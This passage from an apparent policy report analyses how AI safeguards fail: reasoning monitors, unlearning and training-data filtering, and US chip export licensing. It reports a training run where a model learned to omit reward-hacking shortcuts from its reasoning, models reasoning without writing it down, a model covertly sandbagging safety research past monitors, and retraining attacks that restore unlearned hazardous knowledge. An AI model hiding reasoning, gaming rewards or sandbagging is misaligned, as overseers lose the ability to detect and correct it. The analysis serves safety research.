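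The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning from habit, even when they could manage without it. Misbehaving models have written things as plain as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage," which a monitor can easily catch. But habit is a weaker basis for safety because training can change it. Korbak and colleagues also point out that a model that needs to write down some of its reasoning may not write down all of it. It could write down the harmless part and do the incriminating part internally.

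They mainly warn that developers could lose this evidence without meaning to. Training that rewards only correct final answers may let the reasoning drift from readable English. Training the final answers to look good may also affect the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. New designs might let models reason at length without writing anything. And if developers train directly on the reasoning, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive, it may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions.

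### Google's accidental experiment

A Google training run illustrates the last of these dangers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

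Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and was not part of any model Google released. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

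The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, which meant giving up the high scores they earned, or by taking them without writing about them, which kept those scores. Training adjusts a model toward whatever earns the most reward, so it favored the second option. This could happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

A rough calculation shows what a monitor would report if it caught every shortcut the model mentions. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the total rose by 26 percent, the model would take 126 at the end and mention 80. The monitor would report a fall of about 10 percent, even though the number of shortcuts it missed would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the suspicious words would see an even larger fall, of 61 percent. The calculation is approximate because Google measured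 signs of shortcuts in the solutions and did not count every shortcut directly.

The penalty probably caused the change. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is only one pair of small runs, and the effect might be larger or smaller in a full-sized model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

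Google could discover the problem without relying on the reasoning, because the solutions contained evidence of shortcuts. In coding exercises, someone can inspect the program afterward, but in other work the reasoning may be the main clue that something has gone wrong. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in that situation.

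### How much reasoning reveals now

Models also have less need to write things down as they improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK institute's tests of leading models before release. It finds that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out steps. The Chinese news outlet Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

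For tasks below that level of difficulty, a monitor can rely only on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning. Forty minutes of competition mathematics is a lot of reasoning for a monitor to miss, although it doesn't translate directly into other kinds of work. A long cyberattack or a plan to sabotage a research project probably still needs far more steps, and a model carrying one out also has to act, which leaves other traces. Korbak and colleagues were already unsure in 2025 whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning, and that question matters more as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

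The change is gradual and the institute has noticed it, so this part of the failure is fairly graceful so far. But developers could get used to each decline, as NASA did with the shuttle's damaged seals. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure monitorability regularly, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier saved version.

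It may also be possible to restore some of the monitorability that models lose in training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training models specifically to be monitorable helped, whether or not their monitorability had deteriorated. Nobody yet knows how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

The same paper distinguishes three ways this kind of monitoring can fail. The reasoning may leave out the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can understand, or it may state the information clearly and the monitor may still draw the wrong conclusion. A developer that keeps its records can correct a monitor's misreading by having a better monitor read the same text, and may one day be able to decode reasoning that nobody understands today. But no monitor can find information the model never wrote down, and omission is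 the failure that increased in Google's run.

### Do records make the failure graceful?

Records of what users asked for and what the model did remain accurate even if every alarm fails. If Anthropic learns of a new kind of attack in December, it can search any records it still has from November for the same pattern, find earlier victims and warn them. The espionage campaign and the hundreds of account bans support this point. Companies don't keep these records forever, and stolen keys can put the wrong name on them, but the records generally make a failure easier to understand and repair.

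Records of reasoning are less dependable because the failure can affect the record. Someone reviewing the reasoning from the end of Google's run would have found fewer references to shortcuts than at the beginning and might have wrongly concluded that training had gone well, and keeping more of the reasoning would only have reinforced that conclusion.

If a model's reasoning becomes uninformative, a developer that has given the model more freedom because its reasoning looked harmless is worse off than one that never read the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn against this kind of false sense of safety. Developers who read the reasoning but did not rely on it are no worse off, because they can still monitor the model's actions.

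Monitoring works best when people have several kinds of evidence and are ready to stop the model. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks after observing failures that its pre-deployment tests had not covered. Before restoring limited access, the company built tests from those failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. Few people had access to the model, so the company could pause it without disrupting the public.

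Monitoring that works in one case can fail in another. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that another of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

On balance, the evidence supports a narrower version of the claim, that monitoring degrades gracefully when it preserves a record the failure can't alter and someone has a reason to go back and read it. User monitoring often meets the first condition, but the volume of traffic makes the second harder to meet. Reasoning monitoring can fail the first without anyone realizing it, so a developer needs to regularly compare a model's written reasoning with what it did.

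### The five questions for each kind

When user monitoring fails, the harm depends on what the user does before someone notices. The 2025 campaign breached a handful of organizations, and the activist in 2026 breached at least 14. When reasoning monitoring fails, the harm depends more on what the model has permission to do. An unmentioned shortcut in a training exercise does little direct harm, but a similar omission by an agent that maintains a company's security systems could be very harmful.

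When one user evades the monitor, other users don't automatically evade it too, so these failures tend to spread slowly. Overload is the exception, because it weakens the monitoring of everyone at once. If training has taught a model to leave things out of its reasoning, every copy will do the same, including copies that the developer uses to check other models' work.

User misuse has victims and often leaves traces outside the AI company, so banks, security firms, journalists or other developers may notice an attack that the monitor missed. When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts in its reasoning, the usual sign of trouble disappears and no outside complaints replace it. Unless the developer tests for it, this is one of the hardest failures to notice among the measures considered so far.

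After detecting misuse, a developer can ban accounts, cancel stolen keys, warn victims and retrain its classifiers within days, but it can't recover stolen data or evict intruders from someone else's network. A developer that finds a problem with a hosted model's reasoning can replace the model for everyone if it still has a better version or knows how to train one. It also has to treat the reasoning it collected in the meantime as unreliable.

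Monitoring users requires companies to store and sometimes read private conversations, most of them innocent, and people can lose their accounts over false alarms. Reading a model's reasoning intrudes less on users if the model is working on internal tasks. But a developer that refuses all training on that reasoning, to keep its monitor reliable, may give up a safety benefit. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some kinds of training on reasoning could make models substantially safer.

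## Unlearning and filtered training data

Refusals, classifiers and monitors leave a model's dangerous knowledge in place and are meant to control who can use it. A developer can instead try to produce a model that lacks the knowledge, by removing it after training (unlearning) or by filtering the relevant material out of the training data. If either method worked perfectly, a person who got past every other safeguard would gain little, even with an open-weight model.

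Most unlearning only hides knowledge, and a little retraining brings it back. Filtering makes some knowledge much harder to restore, but only one leading developer has published a before-and-after figure for hacking, and the effect was modest.

### How RMU works

Much of this research relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The questions test knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not especially dangerous itself. A model that guesses at random scores about 25 percent.

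The same paper proposed an unlearning method, which Li and colleagues first named CUT. Later studies test a version called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes from the text. RMU scrambles these numbers when the text concerns a dangerous subject and is designed to leave them unchanged otherwise.

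The developer first collects a forget set, such as research papers on dangerous biology, and a retain set of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. The developer also keeps an unaltered copy of the model, then chooses one layer and a random direction in which to push that layer's activations. On the forget set, training penalizes the model for the distance between its activations and a target far along that direction:

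L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Here h(t) stands for the activations for token t, u is the random direction, and c sets how far to push. On the retain set, training penalizes any departure from the activations of the unaltered copy, h₀(t):

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The developer adjusts the parameters to minimize L_forget + α·L_retain. A larger α protects general ability but weakens forgetting. Li and colleagues found they needed to change only the chosen layer and the two before it.

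CUT differed mainly in its direction, which came from comparing the activations for a prompt that called the model a novice with those for a prompt that called it an expert. It reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, while a general-knowledge score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. The knowledge also seemed hard to recover. An automated jailbreak succeeded against another model in fewer than 50 steps, but after that model had gone through CUT, the jailbreak still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours. Li and colleagues took this as a sign of resilience, though they tried it on only one question from each of two subjects.

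### Hidden knowledge

A model that answers a question wrongly may still contain the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. By their definition, unlearning has removed this fact only if the altered parameters reveal nothing about which year is correct. In the notation of information theory,

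I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of parameters after unlearning, and I measures how much one reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised an indirect test. They assembled sets of questions whose answers reveal little or nothing about one another, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to a whole set. They then retrained the model on 628 of the questions and tested it on the other 157. The retraining could not have taught it those 157 answers, so any correct answers beyond those expected from guessing must have survived the unlearning.

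Most of the knowledge survived unlearning. For all three methods tested, including RMU, the retrained model recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy of an original model that had gone through the same retraining. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 60 percent, a model with no knowledge left would still reach 42 percent of that score by guessing. On the same assumption, an 88 percent recovery means that about four-fifths of the knowledge came back.

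The test can show that knowledge was hidden, but it can't prove that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different way, exposing 628 of them might not expose the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because training on some tasks improves performance on others.

Retraining on unrelated material can also undo unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU. A company could therefore undo the unlearning by accident, as with refusals.

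Newer methods did little better in a broad comparison by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They retrained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at five training speeds. RMU had reduced the model's biology score to 25.9 percent, but retraining raised it back above 60 percent within about 40 steps at four of the five speeds. TAR, a method designed to resist retraining, held the score to 30.7 percent after 510 steps at the slowest speed. At a faster speed, the score reached 63.8 percent in about 66 steps, so a test at only the slowest speed would have made TAR look successful.

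### Why the knowledge comes back, and the best results so far

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few dominant directions, which many different texts share, and only slightly along a large number of minor ones. Unlearning mostly shifts the activations along the dominant directions, and retraining on almost any related text shifts them back. In their simplified model, the share of the change that retraining reverses along a given direction is roughly

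1 − exp(−kσ²T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and k is a constant. Suppose activations vary 100 times as much along one direction as along another. By the time retraining has reversed 99 percent of the change along the first, it has reversed less than 5 percent along the second.

Xiao and colleagues therefore tried to concentrate unlearning in the minor directions. Their best combination of techniques cut a model's cybersecurity score from 57.6 to 25.9 percent, and Deeb and Roger's attack raised it only to 31.6 percent. After RMU, the same attack raised the score from 28.7 to 54.6 percent. The combination lowered the model's general knowledge score only from 65.1 to 64.7 percent. The new technique accounted for only part of the resistance to the attack. When it was added to RMU alone, the score after the attack was still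 53.9 percent. In the successful combination, an earlier technique had already lowered the score after the attack from 55.8 to 37.2 percent.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a similar improvement in biology. After retraining on 60 examples, a model treated with a standard unlearning method answered 63 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 36 percent for one that also had the new protection. Sixty examples is a light attack, though, and Zloczower and colleagues showed that defenses that seem strong in short tests can fail when the same attack continues. Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows enough can defeat a broad class of defenses that work by slowing retraining, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size.

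Given these results, it is too early to say that unlearning always fails abruptly. The results show that some recent methods survive the attacks their developers tried, which was also true of CUT in 2024.

### Deep Ignorance

Filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge because the model never learns the material. In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded any document containing two or more terms from a list, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training data. A milder version also used a classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss of ability in unrelated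 subjects.

They then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers related to such threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack, which was more than ten times as long as those the other defenses could withstand. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The same retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations.

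O'Brien and colleagues had to clean up the test to be sure of this. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original biology questions, so a model could do fairly well without knowing any biology. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also tested the model without showing it any choices.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps of retraining could probably run thousands. They expect the training material to be harder to obtain than the computing power, since the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce and cover only a fairly harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. This obstacle would hinder a novice much more than a state, which may already employ people with the knowledge.

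Filtering failed as a safeguard in a simpler test. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well because they could still read and use information they had never learned. This weakness matters more for AI agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little. Their reply is more convincing for a fact that anyone can look up than for a technical paper that a novice couldn't understand without help.

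Circuit breaking complemented filtering by making it harder for models to use dangerous information in a prompt. But no defense tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attack that used both retraining and dangerous text in the prompt. Training models on false information about biological threats also failed to add protection, and often raised their scores.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

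Filters also make mistakes. Dangerous passages turn up in otherwise harmless documents, and a filter strict enough to catch nearly all of them discards a lot of useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of what O'Brien and colleagues' classifier flagged at its strict setting was harmless.

Shilov and colleagues tried a different approach, building on *Gradient Routing* (2024). They trained a model on all the data and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. On text labeled as biology, training could change only the reserved parameters. On text that was clearly about something else, they switched those parameters off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

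This helps with labeling mistakes because biology knowledge ends up in the reserved parameters even when the label is missing. In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained on fewer than one million Spanish tokens.

The recovery tests used models with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, and measured how much biology text each needed before it could predict such text as well as an ordinary model. The ordinary model's training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the table also gives each amount as a share of that total.

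| Method | Biology text needed for recovery | Share of the biology in the original data |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens | 9 percent |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens | 62 percent |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens | 67 percent |
| Deleting the reserved parameters | 92 million tokens | 67 percent |

The shares show the difference between hidden and missing knowledge more clearly than the raw amounts. After RMU, the model needed only a little retraining to recover its knowledge of biology, while after filtering or deletion it needed most of the training required to learn the subject from scratch. The method slowed training by 5 or 6 percent, and part of its apparent resistance came from the model being slightly weaker overall. The models were also tiny by current standards, and ordinary biology stood in for weapons knowledge.

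Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They trained separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At every model size tested, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and both methods worked better as the models grew. When half of the training data had no labels, removing modules worked better than filtering. The filtered models still predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through its training, compared with 60 percent for models with the modules removed.

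A developer could delete the dangerous modules before releasing an open-weight model, or keep them in a hosted model and switch them on only for approved users such as virologists. The second arrangement can fail abruptly. Roland and colleagues found that switching a module back on restores its full ability, so anyone who steals the complete model or tricks the system that approves users gets all of that ability at once.

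### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a near-frontier model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company had noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily with more training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open-weight release and kept the general programming tasks.

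Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it three attempts to produce a working exploit. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent. The newer training therefore added about 57 percentage points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by fewer than 10.

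The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which might stop some attacks. But an attacker who downloads the released model gets about nine-tenths of the unfiltered model's success rate without retraining. Moonshot aimed only to avoid pushing open-weight models past what hosted ones could already do. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's rival open-weight model scored 85.7 percent. Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of small steps applies to that standard too.

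### Rare facts and general skills

The contrast with Deep Ignorance probably reflects what the developers were trying to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. A model can't work out an obscure laboratory finding from general knowledge of biology, just as it can't deduce the year an organization was founded. They suspect that earlier attempts to filter out toxic language were less successful because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be offensive.

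Hacking lies between these cases. It requires some specialized facts, but also skill at reading code, spotting mistakes and testing ideas, which a programming assistant needs too. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly.

Moonshot's result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Maier notes that the new model shares its base with Kimi K3, so the filtering did not remove whatever the base had already learned about security. The filter may also have missed material, since ordinary code contains many repaired security flaws. A fairer test would train two large models from scratch, one without security material, and compare how well they hack.

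Kimi K3 provides some evidence that the data matters. It was strong on general tests but lagged well behind leading US models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. US officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that these outputs would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. If so, K3 was an accidental test of filtering, and the filtering worked fairly well. But K3's successor closed most of the gap even though security material was removed from its later training, so any protection from missing data may not last as general ability improves.

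Removing dangerous knowledge may not remain an effective safeguard in biology either. Making a weapon takes planning and practical problem-solving as well as factual knowledge, and multiple-choice questions mostly test factual knowledge. A more capable model might also infer more of what a filter removed, although none of these studies tested a model capable enough to settle that.

### The shape of each failure

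These methods can be compared by how much dangerous ability an attacker regains as they put more effort into recovering it. With RMU, a few dozen steps of retraining restore most of the knowledge, which is a brittle failure. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the ability stayed low across the range of effort tried, but nobody knows at what point it would rise.

The curve for filtering rises slowly under retraining, because the attacker has to teach the model much of what the developer left out. Deleting modules produces nearly the same curve. If the attacker puts information in the prompt instead, ability jumps at once, but only on the subject of that information, so total ability still rises gradually with the amount of material the attacker can find. Kimi K3.1 Pro's curve starts near the top, so an attacker has little left to recover.

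Filtering therefore comes closest to graceful degradation, but the slow climb applies only to the first attacker. Others can then download the result, as they can with a model whose refusals have been stripped.

### The five questions for unlearning and filtering

The size of a failure depends on how much ability comes back. Retraining after RMU can restore nearly all the lost knowledge, while giving a filtered model a document adds only what the document contains. If the dangerous ability is a general skill, the failure may already be large at release.

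Retraining an unlearned model usually restores its knowledge of a whole subject, because unlearning tends to hide related facts in the same way. If the model is hosted, only the customer who retrained it can use the restored knowledge. Information in a prompt helps only the people who have it, unless someone adds it to a shared search tool.

Failures of unlearning are hard to detect, even for the developer, because test scores look excellent until someone tries the right attack and the altered parameters reveal little. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) says one limitation of RMU is that people can't interpret its changes. A developer that filters its training data can at least inspect what it removed and search the rest for what it missed.

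Unlearning is easier to repair than data filtering when the developer hosts the model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested resisted retraining, but that a developer who still controls the model can reapply the unlearning with little compute after a customer has retrained it. Correcting a filter's mistake properly means repeating the training, which is extremely expensive for a large model, so a developer would more likely cover the gap with unlearning or a classifier. The developer can make neither repair to copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

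The main side effect is that legitimate users also lose knowledge. CUT barely changed Zephyr-7B's overall general-knowledge score but sharply reduced its scores on introductory virology and computer security. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, RMU for biology lowered a model's general-knowledge score from 65.1 to 45.5 percent. Filtering did less damage to knowledge of unrelated subjects, but a model without virology knowledge is less useful to people developing vaccines. Removable modules would help them only if they could get approval to use the complete model.

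## Licensing: the case of US chip export controls

A license is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as flying paying passengers, selling a medicine or exporting a weapon. A developer can filter its training data or add a classifier on its own, but licensing needs officials to examine applicants, check what they do afterward and punish people who act without permission. Licensing can fail at any of these steps, sometimes because of the officials themselves.

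### Licenses for AI developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known proposal to license AI developers. Under a deployment license, a company would need approval before widely releasing a new frontier model, as companies in other high-risk industries often do. Anderljung and colleagues thought this might not be enough for a model capable of large-scale harm, and suggested adding a license for development. To get one, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. They conceded that such rules could burden the developers of 2023 more than the risk justified, and reserved them for models that might pose a much greater danger to public safety.

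*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for such approvals, reports that the heads of OpenAI and the research organization RAND backed licensing before the US Senate, and that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework for it. Congress did not take it up. In May 2026, Asterisk described AI as largely unregulated at the federal level and only sparsely regulated by the states. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

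The European Union's AI Act also relies mostly on duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to notify the European Commission, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission can fine them or demand that they withdraw a model, but they don't need its approval to release one. China comes closer to licensing. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion has to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, who in practice test the service before it can launch. The rules apply only to public services, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering.

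US export licensing for AI chips is a better test of how licensing fails than these systems are, because it has a much larger public record of bypasses.

### How the chip license works

In October 2022, the US government began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, extended the requirement a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau writes the rules, decides on license applications and investigates violations.

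US policy has changed often. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Commerce Department began requiring a license in April 2025 even for the H20, which Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules, and the government lifted the restriction in July. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license the more powerful H200, and they now decide case by case. The exporter has to certify that its shipments to China won't exceed half of what it ships to US customers, and that the buyer will screen people who use the chips remotely. An independent US laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment.

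Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally avoid the license requirement by renting chips instead of buying them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data center in Malaysia could therefore buy restricted chips and rent them to a Chinese company that could not get a license to buy them.

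A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide significant computing to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to its foreign subsidiaries. The threshold for significant computing is 12 million units on the bureau's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 or H200 chips at about 15,800 units each. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

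The rule also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary found a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. Nobody can yet say how well the new rule works, and all the evidence on smuggling predates it.

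### How many chips get through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. It added that the number would ideally be in the tens or hundreds, well below what a single AI lab needs.

Two years later, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and ship them to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies that buy in bulk and send on some of the chips. The researchers ran the simulation many times to see how the totals varied, drawing unknown quantities, such as the number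 of front companies and the size of their orders, at random from plausible ranges. As a rough check, they found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called that data patchy and likely unreliable.

In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a newer estimate of chip smuggling, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. Its researchers collected allegations of chips leaving the legal supply chain, discounted them for errors and scaled them up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. Both methods should measure the same chips, since every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer. The combined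 median was 660,000 through the end of 2025, or about a third of China's AI computing.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. If the known cases brought 130,000 H100-equivalents into China, and investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 520,000. At a detection rate of 10 percent, the total is 1.3 million, and at 80 percent it is about 160,000. Epoch AI treats all three rates as plausible, and chose 25 percent as its central value partly because authorities detect tax evasion at roughly that rate.

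The table gives each estimate in H100-equivalents, as converted by Epoch AI. One estimate is by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy.

| Estimate | Years covered | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
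| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's researchers borrowed much of their resale model from CNAS. All the estimates also depend on the same few indictments and newspaper investigations.

### Prosecutions and the money behind them

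In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) counts four federal cases between November 2025 and October 2026, in which prosecutors charged eleven people over about $974 million in chips and servers. The cases follow one pattern, in which a front company buys the hardware, false paperwork names someone else as the buyer, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China. The smallest case involved a Tampa company whose name suggested a real estate business, which exported 400 older A100 chips before agents stopped another 50 H200s. In the largest, prosecutors allege that three people sold $2.5 billion of servers made by the US company Supermicro to a firm in Southeast Asia, which forwarded at least $510 million worth to China.

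Most of the known smuggling comes from a few very large cases. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 of these, and suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for another 111,000. The Tampa case accounts for 126, so one large front company can divert about as much computing power as a thousand rings of that size.

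The Megaspeed figure is also the most doubtful. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia's auditors could not find about 50,000 of them in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total falls to about 171,000. Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimates, also relays a report from two unnamed people that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China through another set of deals, which may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

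The bureau has little money to investigate any of this. CNAS calculated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. That budget had fallen in real terms while the bureau took on the new chip controls and sanctions work after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2025, the White House asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes bipartisan objections to a proposal to cut it.

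### Why chips leak slowly and model weights don't

Even a poorly enforced chip license can degrade fairly gracefully, because each chip does a limited amount of computing, needs electricity and cooling, and can be in only one place at a time. The Tampa company's 400 chips amount to about 0.02 percent of Epoch AI's median total. A smuggled chip also loses relative value as manufacturers release better ones. Nvidia's H100 has about three times the capacity of the earlier A100, and its B200 has more than twice the capacity of the H100.

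The license requirement also raises the price for buyers who evade it. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, so a Chinese company with a fixed budget gets perhaps half to two-thirds as many. On a harm curve, H rises with each smuggled shipment, but there is no obvious point at which protection disappears. The curve probably steepens once a single lab has enough chips for a large training run, which is why CNAS compared the number of chips smuggled with the number one lab needs.

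A license for model weights, another name for a model's trained parameters, would fail very differently. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Suppose 100 licensed customers abroad each have a 1 percent chance of letting everything they hold leak. If they hold equal numbers of chips, 1 percent of the chips will leak on average. If each holds a copy of the same model, the chance that at least one copy leaks is

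1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

and one copy is enough, because whoever has it can duplicate it without limit. A license might still stop law-abiding companies from selling access to a stolen model, but it could not restore the secrecy on which the protection depended.

US regulations briefly included such a license. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of certain model weights and set up a worldwide system of chip licenses. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights.

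The two kinds of leak are connected because chips are used to train model weights. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that suggest Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes this. If the filings are accurate, a limited number of smuggled chips may have helped to train the open-weight Kimi models, and counting the chips alone would understate the effect of the leak.

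### Failure from within

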